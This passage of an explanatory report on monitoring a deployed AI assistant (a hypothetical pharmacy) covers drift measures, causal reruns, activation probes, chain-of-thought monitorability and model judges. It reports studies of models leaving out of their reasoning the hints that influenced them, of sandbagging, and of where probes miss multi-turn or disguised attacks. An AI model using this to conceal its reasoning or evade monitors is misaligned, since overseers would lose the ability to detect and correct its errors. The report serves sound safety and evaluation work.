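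Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their categories often concern what the user intended, and they write that they "never directly observe the ground truth". They could only check whether the model's labels matched people's labels, which they did on 149 public messages using Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For classifying messages as asking, doing or expressing, the model scored 0.74 against the most common human label, while pairs of people scored 0.60 against each other. For topic, the scores were 0.56 and 0.47.

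The model identified a message's purpose about as well as a person would, but a person reading one message can also be wrong. The model's score for whether users were satisfied with the exchange was only 0.14, and people barely agreed with each other on that either.

Anthropic has seen both false positives and false negatives. Tamkin and colleagues found that safety classifiers had flagged harmless conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, apparently because the text was full of weapons and damage. They also found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords, all on one topic. No single conversation broke the rules, and staff concluded that the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation only after investigating them.

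The pharmacy should therefore record what a message contains, for example "asks about a dose above the leaflet's maximum", and avoid categories such as "wants to overdose". A pharmacist who follows up with the customer may learn her purpose. Until then, the assistant needs an answer that is safe for all three customers. (What happened to them afterwards is a question about user outcomes, which a later section covers.)

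### Measuring drift

Such categories let the pharmacy compare months and look for drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and articles, distinguishes two forms of drift. Data drift is a shift of the inputs away from the training data, as when more customers start asking about doses. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and predictions. For example, if a regulator halves a maximum dose, last year's correct answer is now wrong. Customers may still ask exactly the same questions, so measuring the questions alone would not detect the change.

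A common measure of data drift is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the traffic from an old and a new period into the same categories and calculates:

PSI = the sum, over all categories, of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A category adds zero if its share stays the same and a positive amount if its share rises or falls, so changes in opposite directions cannot cancel out. By convention, analysts treat a total below 0.1 as too small to need attention.

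Suppose questions about changing a dose rise from 2% to 6% of the pharmacy's traffic:

| Category | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose changes | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.099 | 0.044 |
| Everything else | 0.98 | 0.94 | −0.04 | −0.042 | 0.002 |

The index is about 0.046, less than half the customary threshold of 0.1. At 10,000 requests a month, dose-change questions have gone from 200 to 600 without triggering an alarm. Their share would have to reach about 8.6%, more than four times its old level, before the index passed the threshold. Splitting "everything else" into more categories doesn't change the index if they all shrink in proportion.

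A harmless change can set off the alarm. If questions about opening hours rise from 30% to 46% of traffic before a public holiday, the two-category index is about 0.11. The formula measures how much the overall mix has changed and doesn't account for how dangerous each category is.

Dangerous categories of request therefore need their own counts and alarms. If dose-change questions normally make up 2% of 10,000 monthly requests, random variation would usually keep their count between about 170 and 230. A count of 600 is far outside that range. A pharmacist would still need to read some of the messages to find the cause, which might be a news story, a shortage of one tablet strength or a confusing new leaflet. More questions about doses mean more chances for a dangerous answer, but they don't show that the assistant has given one.

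Separate counts also have weaknesses, because normal traffic varies with the calendar as well as by chance. Microsoft researchers who studied 37.5 million conversations with its Copilot assistant found more programming on weekdays, more gaming at weekends and a spike in relationship questions on Valentine's Day, according to IBM's *The hidden rhythms in our AI use*. A pharmacy should compare a December week with other December weeks if it can. Product changes also alter what people ask for. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% after the company released a new image tool in April 2026.

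The classifier can also make requests appear to drift when they haven't. If it wrongly puts 1% of the other 9,800 requests into the dose-change category, it adds 98 false cases to a true count of 200. A new version of the classifier could suddenly raise or lower the number of false cases. The pharmacy can detect this by running every new version on a fixed set of messages that people have labelled.

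Sampling also affects the results. OpenAI's two data series use the same classifier instructions, but they show different growth in information seeking. Its share rose from 14% to 24% in a year in the 2025 study, while Search Engine Journal reports a rise from 16.7% to 18.3% in Signals over nearly the same period. An analyst who compared the study's 24% with the Signals figure of 20.2% for September 2026 would report a fall, even though the share rose within Signals.

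Drift checks should cover all the inputs in the first table, including the mix of leaflet suppliers and the length of tool results. The formula cannot be calculated for a completely new category, because the category's old share is zero. Analysts usually solve this by adding a small number to every share, but the result then depends on the number they choose. For a dangerous category, it is simpler to set an alarm for the first case.

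### Testing whether an input caused the response

Drift in the leaflets might coincide with a rise in wrong answers, but that would not prove the leaflets caused it. For a single request, the pharmacy can test for a cause by sending the model the original inputs again, then sending them without the suspect input, and comparing the results.

Outputs vary, so one run with the faulty leaflet and one without it are too few. If the true error rate is 40% with the leaflet and 5% without it, a single pair of runs would show the expected pattern, an error with the leaflet and none without, only 38% of the time.

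So the pharmacy runs each version 100 times. With the faulty leaflet, 40 answers are wrong, and without it, 5 are wrong. The difference is 35 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.105

The leaflet therefore raises the error rate by 35 percentage points, plus or minus about 10. If the rates were the same but each version had been run only 10 times, the margin would be about 33 points, and the experiment could barely distinguish a large effect from none. Reviewers should judge the answers without knowing which version produced them, and everything else, including the model version, instructions and temperature, should stay the same.

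The comparison also helps estimate whether the leaflet caused the original mistake. If the leaflet never prevents an error that would otherwise occur, then it caused about 35 of the 40 wrong answers, and the other five would have happened anyway. On that assumption, the chance that it caused the customer's wrong answer is roughly seven in eight.

Removing the leaflet takes away its correct information as well as the misprint. The model then has to answer from its training, which could introduce new errors. To find out whether the misprint caused the problem, the pharmacy should also run the request 100 times with a corrected leaflet. A large improvement with the corrected leaflet is better evidence that the misprint was the cause than a large improvement with no leaflet.

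A result near zero can also mislead. If the customer's saved note contains the same wrong strength as the leaflet, either one alone may be enough to cause the model's error. Removing only the leaflet would then change little, and the pharmacy might wrongly rule it out as a cause. To find such overlaps, the pharmacy has to remove each suspect input separately and then both together.

Some parts of the original request are beyond recovery:

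- *The old model.* The developer may have withdrawn the version that answered the customer. Reruns on its replacement measure the replacement.
- *The outside world.* Stock levels and web pages change. The pharmacy can supply recorded tool results, but if the model makes a different tool call without the leaflet, there is no recorded result to give it. The reruns must also use a dummy ordering tool, or they could send out real tablets.
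- *The customer's reactions.* If an early answer changes, her next message would probably have changed too. Her recorded messages are reliable only up to the first different answer.
- *The exact computation.* The grouping of requests on the developer's hardware can affect the output, and the pharmacy cannot recreate it. Reruns estimate how often an error occurs under given inputs, and may never reproduce the particular answer she received.

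The 35-point difference applies only to that customer's question and that leaflet. To learn how many other customers received wrong answers because of the misprint, the pharmacy would have to find the other requests that used the misprinted leaflet and test a sample of them. Replaying a whole incident across several agents raises further difficulties, which a later section covers.

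## Measuring what happens inside the model

Rerunning a request with and without a leaflet can show that the leaflet changed the answer, but not how the model processed it. Two kinds of measurement give a partial view of the steps in between. An activation probe reads the numbers a model computes while it processes text, and a reviewer or a second model can read the chain of thought, if the model writes one.

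### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every list using the other lists available to it, so the list for "tablets" can come to carry information about which tablets, what strength and who is asking. The numbers for one token at one layer are called activations, and the whole list is an activation vector. The numbers acquire their roles during training, without anyone assigning them meanings, and a single number is usually impossible to interpret alone.

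A linear probe combines the numbers into one score:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

h is the activation vector, and w is a list of weights of the same length. To get w·h, the software multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the products. The constant b shifts the total, and the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose h had only three numbers, (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), with w = (1.0, 0.5, 1.5) and b = −2. Then w·h = 0.5 − 0.6 + 3.0 = 2.9, and the score is sigmoid(2.9 − 2) = sigmoid(0.9), or about 0.71. The score rises as h moves in the direction of w. A score of 0.71 can be read as a 71% chance of danger only if someone has checked that about 71% of real cases with that score are dangerous.

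Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but the sum still takes little compute because the model has already produced those numbers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. A probe on all 46 layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

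Only someone who runs the model can read its activations. A pharmacy that rents a model through an API therefore depends on the developer for probes, but it can build its own if it runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

### Building a probe

Suppose the pharmacy runs such a model and wants to flag conversations about taking more than the maximum dose. To train a probe, it needs examples of these conversations and of harmless ones. Real examples are scarce and private, and *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that training data for probes is almost always artificial. As the title indicates, the amount needed depends more on the variety of situations than on how difficult the concept is. A probe trained on five hundred versions of one adult's question about painkillers may miss a parent's question about a child's syrup.

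The harmless examples need equal care. If every dangerous conversation sounds distressed and every harmless one sounds calm, the probe may learn to detect distress. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) included "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how a famous data breach had worked.

The pharmacy must then choose which activations to read. Kramár and colleagues used one layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer and found that performance fell when they used fewer. The probe also has to combine the scores for a conversation's many tokens into one verdict, for instance by taking the average or the highest.

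Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty and leaves the language model unchanged. The usual penalty is −ln(score) for a dangerous conversation and −ln(1 − score) for a harmless one. A score of 0.71 gives a penalty of 0.34 if the conversation is dangerous and 1.24 if it is harmless, so the mistake leads to a larger adjustment of w and b.

A probe that works while the model is still writing needs a further adjustment. Two customers might open with the same remark about a headache, but only one goes on to ask about doubling the maximum dose. If every token counted equally, training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight to tokens that the probe already scores as harmful, so the harmless opening hardly counts. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, which stops one odd word from triggering a flag.

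The pharmacy needs a threshold to turn scores into flags. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. Attacks are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. The pharmacy might give missed cases more weight, since a false alarm would take a pharmacist only a few minutes to check.

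The last step is to test the probe in shadow mode, where it scores live conversations but takes no action. Pharmacists check a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations, which should exclude any used to train the probe or set its threshold. Kramár and colleagues also used different types of data, setting the threshold on ordinary requests unrelated to coding and testing it on coding requests. This made it harder for a probe to score well by fitting one kind of traffic.

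### Probes in production

Findings by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind informed the probes that Google has deployed on Gemini. Their study covers requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They tested probes only on users' requests, not on the model's answers.

The table compares three methods: a simple linear probe that averages over all tokens, the probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify each request. A false alarm is a harmless request that the method flagged, and a miss is an attack it did not flag.

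| Test | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms, very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Misses, short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Misses, attacks in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Misses, attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
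| Misses, attacks that another model disguised | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the researchers built the long attacks in a similar way, by adding a dangerous request to a large amount of harmless code. A ten-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes about one part in 90,000 to an average over the whole prompt, which explains why the simple probe missed almost all of these attacks. The selected probe calculates weighted averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest, so text outside a window can't dilute the signal within it.

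Using the highest score causes the opposite problem, because a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to cross the threshold by accident. One such probe caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost.

The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. An overall error figure can hide such gaps. The simple probe's weighted error was only 6.18%, largely because the formula gives most of the weight to ordinary traffic. However, the selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

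At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards, with the threshold set so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The test cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so it provides little evidence about how the probe handles prompts as long as Google's.

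For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran a complete system in shadow mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe was the light first check in the two-stage approach described earlier. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. That rate measures how often the system would interrupt users, but not how many dangerous requests it missed.

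NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI also uses probes as the first layer of a larger monitoring system, which a later section covers.

A probe can fail on unfamiliar text, even when the text is short and nobody is attacking the system. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one collection of maths problems had an AUROC of 0.63 on another, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Comparing each activation with those of fixed reference examples raised the AUROC to 0.75.

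Updating the model can also make a probe unreliable, because w was fitted to the activations of one version. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines the common case where the deployed model changes but the probe does not. After every update, the pharmacy should rerun the probe on a fixed set of labelled conversations, as it does for a new topic classifier, and log the probe version and threshold with each score.

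Small numerical differences between servers are less of a concern. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), researchers trained 768 probes and found that changing the batch size or numerical precision did not harm probes reading a fixed prompt. But if those differences change the words the model writes, the probe will read different text.

### Whether the model uses what a probe detects

Suppose investigators return to the refill request in which the model ordered 20 mg instead of 10 mg. A probe trained to detect "this patient's dose has gone up" gives it a high score. The investigators might be tempted to conclude that they have found the cause, but there are three separate claims to establish:

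- *The information is decodable.* The probe can predict from the activations whether a conversation mentions a dose increase.
- *The model uses the information.* Changing it changes the strengths that the model orders.
- *The information caused this output.* Without it, the model would have ordered 10 mg for this customer.

The probe's accuracy on new conversations is evidence only that the information can be decoded from the model's activations. If the customer's saved note mentions a higher dose, the activations may well carry traces of that note whether or not the model relies on it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that accompanies dose increases, such as a mention of a recent doctor's appointment.

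*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) similarly warns that, in monitors for agents, better prediction from activations is not evidence of a causal state. It cites earlier work in which using a predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 to intervene could make an agent less successful.

To test whether the model uses the information, the investigators have to change the activations and let the model continue. They can remove the probe's direction with this formula:

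new h = h − ((w·h) ÷ (w·w)) × w

In the three-number example, w·h is 2.9 and w·w is 3.5, so subtracting about 0.83 times w from h makes w·h zero. After this change, w·h is zero for every text, so the probe gives them all the same score.

The investigators could apply the removal to several hundred requests in which the dose had gone up. If the model went back to ordering the old strengths, that would be evidence that it uses the direction. They could also add a multiple of w to h in requests where the dose had not changed. If the model began ordering higher strengths, that would be further evidence.

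To test what caused the original mistake, they can repeat the leaflet experiment on the customer's own request, removing the direction instead of the leaflet. If wrong strengths become much rarer, the direction probably contributed to her order. Adding the direction to other people's requests would show only that it *can* produce a wrong order, and hers might have had another cause.

These experiments can mislead too. As with duplicated inputs, removing one direction may have no effect if the model holds the same information along others. The direction may also overlap with others, so removing it could damage the model's reading of the leaflet. A useful control is to remove a randomly chosen direction, changing the activations by the same amount. If that reduces the errors just as much, the improvement has nothing to do with dose increases. Adding too large a multiple of w can push the activations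 outside their normal range and produce behaviour that would never occur in use.

An operator who only wants to raise flags doesn't need any of this. Being able to decode the information is enough, provided that the probe keeps working on real traffic.

### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought is much easier to read than activations. Before placing the order, the model might write that a saved note lists 20 mg, that the customer's message gives 10 mg, and that it will follow the note. An investigator reading this would have a plausible explanation in seconds.

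The explanation could still be incomplete, because a model can be influenced by something its chain of thought omits. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it states the factors that influenced the output.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer, in experiments recounted in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so length did not indicate completeness.

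Those models are now old, and the results do not apply to every later model. Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six types of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. They also varied by type of hint, and models acknowledged only 35.5% of the "consistency" hints that had changed their answers.

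A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. The counts alone aren't enough to show this, since a model has little reason to mention a hint in a short multiple-choice answer. Still, someone who reads only the answers will probably miss a lot.

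The classification method also affects these percentages. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A difference of five points between two models could therefore come from the classifier.

### OpenAI's monitorability tests

A monitor does not always need a faithful chain of thought. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can fill in that fact can still follow the chain. They therefore measure *monitorability*, how well a monitor can predict a given property of the model's behaviour. Monitorability can fail because the chain omits relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it.

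OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, of three types:

- *Intervention tests* change something in the model's input and ask whether a monitor can identify that change as the reason the behaviour changed. The pharmacy could add a note saying "takes 20 mg" and see whether a monitor detects its influence on the order.
- *Process tests* use tasks with a limited number of valid solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
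- *Outcome-property tests* use a property of the output that researchers can check reliably, such as cheating on a coding task. The pharmacy could test whether a monitor can tell when the assistant claims to have checked the stock but the log contains no such tool call.

The main score, g-mean², is sensitivity multiplied by specificity (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026). Sensitivity is the same as recall, and specificity is the share of cases without the property that are left unflagged. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 cases with the property and leaves 90 of 100 others unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging everything scores 0, because specificity is 0, and tossing a coin scores about 0.25. The score does not depend on how common the property is, so it isn't enough to predict what share of flags will be correct in real traffic.

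In intervention tests, the score must account for errors the model would have made anyway. Suppose the model orders the wrong strength in 30% of runs without the note and 70% with it. As with the misprinted leaflet, about 40 of every 70 wrong orders are due to the note. A monitor should not be penalized for not attributing the other 30 to it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines an outcome as intervention-caused if it occurs with the intervention but would not occur without it. Nobody can observe both versions of a single run, so the tests compare rates over many runs.

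With few runs, a chance difference can look like an effect. OpenAI ran each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and originally kept every problem in which the behaviour was more common with the intervention. But even if an intervention has no effect, about half of the problems can show an increase by chance. Any monitor will then appear to fail, because the researchers are testing whether it detects an influence that doesn't exist.

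In a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run. Guan and colleagues found that the model had largely stopped sandbagging and that noise had produced the apparent drop. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is large enough to count and the other 40% to calculate the score. Under this rule, too few problems qualified from about training step 600 onwards, so they no longer report a score for those steps.

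In its original results, from December 2025, OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable". In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, but monitorability scores were very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with the user. Asking a model follow-up questions about what it had done could also improve monitoring, especially if the monitor could read the new chain of thought as well as the reply.

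OpenAI released most of the test data in April 2026, and other groups have begun to use it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma, which generates text by a different method, was about as monitorable as the corresponding Gemma model, even though its reasoning was shorter. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one outcome-property test available, so a monitor had nothing to detect and there was no score to report. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of another model with the same data and the split between selection and scoring.

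In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. By September, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports that chain-of-thought monitoring was weaker again in some tests.

OpenAI's researchers expect the decline to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models perform without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better base models tended to be more capable without written reasoning, and some kinds of training increased models' control over it. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the results give operators good reason to repeat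 the tests for each new model rather than rely on an earlier model's score.

### When internal readings are worth having

Internal readings can be available sooner than checks on outcomes, which may come weeks too late. A probe can score the customer's request before the model writes an answer or calls the ordering tool. Internal readings can also reveal problems that leave no sign in the output. For example, the model might order the correct strength after confusing two patients who take the same tablets. The order would pass every check on the output, but the chain of thought could expose the confusion, which could lead to a wrong order for another patient.

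Some evidence also suggests that probes provide information that text classifiers don't. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Together, the probe and one classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

However, a wrong order is a hazard whatever happened inside the model, and the pharmacy can find it by comparing the order with the prescription. That comparison takes little effort and still works after a model update. Anyone with both records can repeat it, including a regulator who could never obtain the activations. Researchers also rely on outputs and outcomes to validate probes, since they usually need to know what the model was asked, what it did or what followed to decide whether a flag was right.

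Internal signs can also exaggerate danger. A model may consider 20 mg in its chain of thought, notice the mismatch and order 10 mg. Counting the discarded idea as an error would make a careful model look worse than one that never checked. Punishing a model for such thoughts in training could be worse still, because the model might learn to stop writing them down. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought so that it stays informative.

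The case for internal readings is therefore strongest when the output is hard to judge or a later check would come too late. For the refill request, the pharmacy should rely first on comparing the output with the prescription. In a long conversation about doses, where each answer seems reasonable and no record contains the right one, a probe or a reading of the chain of thought could pick out cases for a pharmacist to review.

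## Measuring what the system says and does

The pharmacy has no prescription to check most of the assistant's answers against, so it has to define what makes an answer unsafe before it can count the unsafe ones.

### Writing a rubric for unsafe answers

A rubric is a written set of grades with rules for assigning them. Microsoft's researchers define a vague concept such as stereotyping before they label any responses, as Ray describes in *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*.

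Graders without a rubric often disagree about how much an error matters. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two language models grade the importance of 171 details that an AI-written clinical note could get wrong. Their Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.18. Two models with a written rubric reached 0.66 on 683 details. The second test used different models and details, so the rubric may not deserve all the credit, but kappa was still 0.50 to 0.56 in a design closer to the first. (The researchers work for a company that sells evaluation tools.)

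Hospitals already have scales for medication errors. The pharmacists in *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews* used an index that runs from A to I, where B is an error that never reached the patient and I is a death. Reviewers who have only the assistant's answer can't use most of that index, because they don't know what the customer did next. They can judge what might have followed. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) graded clinical errors in this way, with World Health Organization classes that run from no harm to death. The pharmacy could shorten those classes to four grades:

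| Grade | What could happen if the customer followed the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | She would be no worse off | A correct answer that is twice as long as necessary |
| 1, minor | She might have brief, mild symptoms | Advice to take a tablet at a time of day that makes slight dizziness more likely |
| 2, moderate | She might need treatment but would probably recover fully | Advice that she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets for weeks without asking a pharmacist |
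| 3, severe | She might need emergency treatment, suffer permanent injury or die | Advice to take methotrexate every day for arthritis, when the correct dose is once a week |

The grades should also cover what the assistant leaves out. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), an expert panel rated both the harm from following a piece of medical advice and the harm from not giving it.

Most arguments between graders will be about borderline cases, so the rubric should settle the common ones in advance:

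- *The customer writes "for my daughter" and gives no age.* An adult dose that could poison a small child gets grade 3, because the assistant had reason to ask.
- *The assistant gives a dangerous dose and corrects it two messages later.* The first answer keeps its grade, since the customer may already have taken the tablets. The correction counts only towards the grade for the whole conversation.
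- *The answer repeats an error in an outdated leaflet.* The answer gets the grade its content deserves, and the reviewer records the leaflet as a possible cause in a separate field.
- *The customer says she has taken ten tablets, and the assistant refuses to discuss overdoses.* A refusal without urgent medical advice gets grade 3.

A rubric for a language model needs much the same qualities as one for people. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for a model that classifies text under any policy it is given, recommends including instructions, definitions, criteria and short examples of text that violates the policy and text that doesn't. It advises against words such as "usually" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. In early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, and adding more policies to the same prompt slightly reduced accuracy. The pharmacy might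 therefore use separate rubrics for doses and privacy.

Fox and colleagues tell a grader who is torn between two grades to choose the lower one, which keeps a study from exaggerating its findings. For a pharmacy looking for dangerous answers, grading too low is the worse mistake, so it could send the answers a grader is torn over to a second pharmacist instead.

### Choosing a judge

| Judge | Cost and speed | Typical errors | How to calibrate it against human labels |
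|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Almost free; milliseconds | Misses unexpected wording; flags harmless text that contains a forbidden number | Have pharmacists label samples of passed and flagged answers, then revise the rule |
| Trained classifier | Cheap and fast to run; expensive to label and retrain | Copies errors in its training labels; fails on unfamiliar text | Set the threshold on labelled answers that were not in the training data |
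| Language-model judge | Cents per answer; often seconds | Misses omissions; reacts to the topic; changes its verdict with the prompt | Measure recall and specificity on labelled answers, and repeat after any change to the model or prompt |
| Expert | Dollars per answer; hours or days | Overlooks errors; disagrees with colleagues | Have two experts grade the same answers separately, then discuss the differences |

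A rule might flag any answer that mentions more tablets than the daily maximum. It would catch "take 12 tablets a day" but miss "take two every hour until the pain stops", and it would wrongly flag "never take 12 tablets a day".

A trained classifier can handle more varied wording, but it learns from thousands of labelled examples and not from the policy behind the labels, so changing the rubric means retraining it. A language-model judge takes the rubric as input along with each answer, so the pharmacy can edit the rubric in minutes, but the judge needs a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. For topics such as self-harm, OpenAI uses the two-stage approach described earlier, with small classifiers ahead of the judge. It also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands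 of good labels could still outperform the judge.

Expert grading costs far more than model grading. Fox and colleagues paid $44.19 for 1,760 model gradings, or about 2.5 cents each. If a pharmacist costs $60 an hour and needs two minutes per answer, each grading costs $2. At those rates, grading 10,000 answers would cost about $250 with the model and $20,000 with the pharmacist, who would need about 333 hours.

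Model judges do not reliably err on the side of caution. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, a model judge wrongly flagged 43 safe responses out of 500 because of their topic, and missed only three unsafe ones. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested four judges on human-rights violations and found the opposite tendency in three of them, which missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses. One judge's safety filter also repeatedly blocked it from grading the violations.

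Omissions are especially hard for model judges to detect. Fox and colleagues tested whether judges rated a flawed clinical note below a correct version of the same note. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the question helped little, but judges did better when the model listed the facts from the consultation and then checked the note for each one. Even so, the more sensitive of their two methods found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones. The pharmacy's judge should list the leaflet warnings that apply to a customer's question and check the answer for each one.

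Experts also make mistakes. Two physicians in *IatroBench* (2026) graded the harm from omissions in 100 answers and chose the same grade 69% of the time. A model judge matched the first physician just as often. Training can improve consistency. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists classified the same patient records and discussed their differences before working alone. By then, their kappa was at least 0.77 for the type of error and 0.76 for its severity.

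### Calibrating the judge

To calibrate a model judge, the pharmacy needs a set of answers graded by both the judge and the pharmacists. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using such a set to estimate the judge's recall and specificity, and reporting a margin of uncertainty. Suppose the pharmacists grade 1,000 answers and find 20 harmful ones, of which the judge flagged 18. The judge's measured recall is 90%, but with so few harmful answers, its true recall could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. Adding known harmful answers to the set would narrow the range, provided they resemble the harmful answers the system gives in use.

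Errors in the human labels distort the judge's measured accuracy. If the pharmacists miss a harmful answer that the judge flags, the flag is counted as a false alarm. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that uncorrected figures then measure the judge's agreement with the labeller, which may differ from its accuracy.

A calibration may also fail when the system changes. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared an agent's responses with and without memory, using a model judge and a human annotator on the same 855 cases:

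| | Without memory | With memory | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the human | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) | 11 points |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) | 20 points |

The judge missed very few unsafe responses from either version of the agent, but its false alarms rose from 35 without memory to 112 with it. Relying on the judge alone would have made the effect of memory look nearly twice as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against sharing one calibration across models by default.

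A judge's accuracy can also vary by type of error. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that a simple correction brought judges' scores close to human scores on most measures, but the gap was largest on safety. The pharmacy should therefore check how well the judge scores dangerous doses separately from how well it scores, say, politeness.

### Why 98% agreement can be misleading

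Suppose two pharmacists grade the same 1,000 answers as harmful or safe:

| | B says harmful | B says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says harmful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A says safe | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 answers, or 98%. But when A marks an answer harmful, B agrees only half the time. Almost all of their agreement is on safe answers, and two people who each marked 20 answers at random would agree on most of those too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

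κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.98, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Each pharmacist marks 2% of answers harmful and 98% safe, so:

p_e = (0.02 × 0.02) + (0.98 × 0.98) = 0.9608

κ = (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

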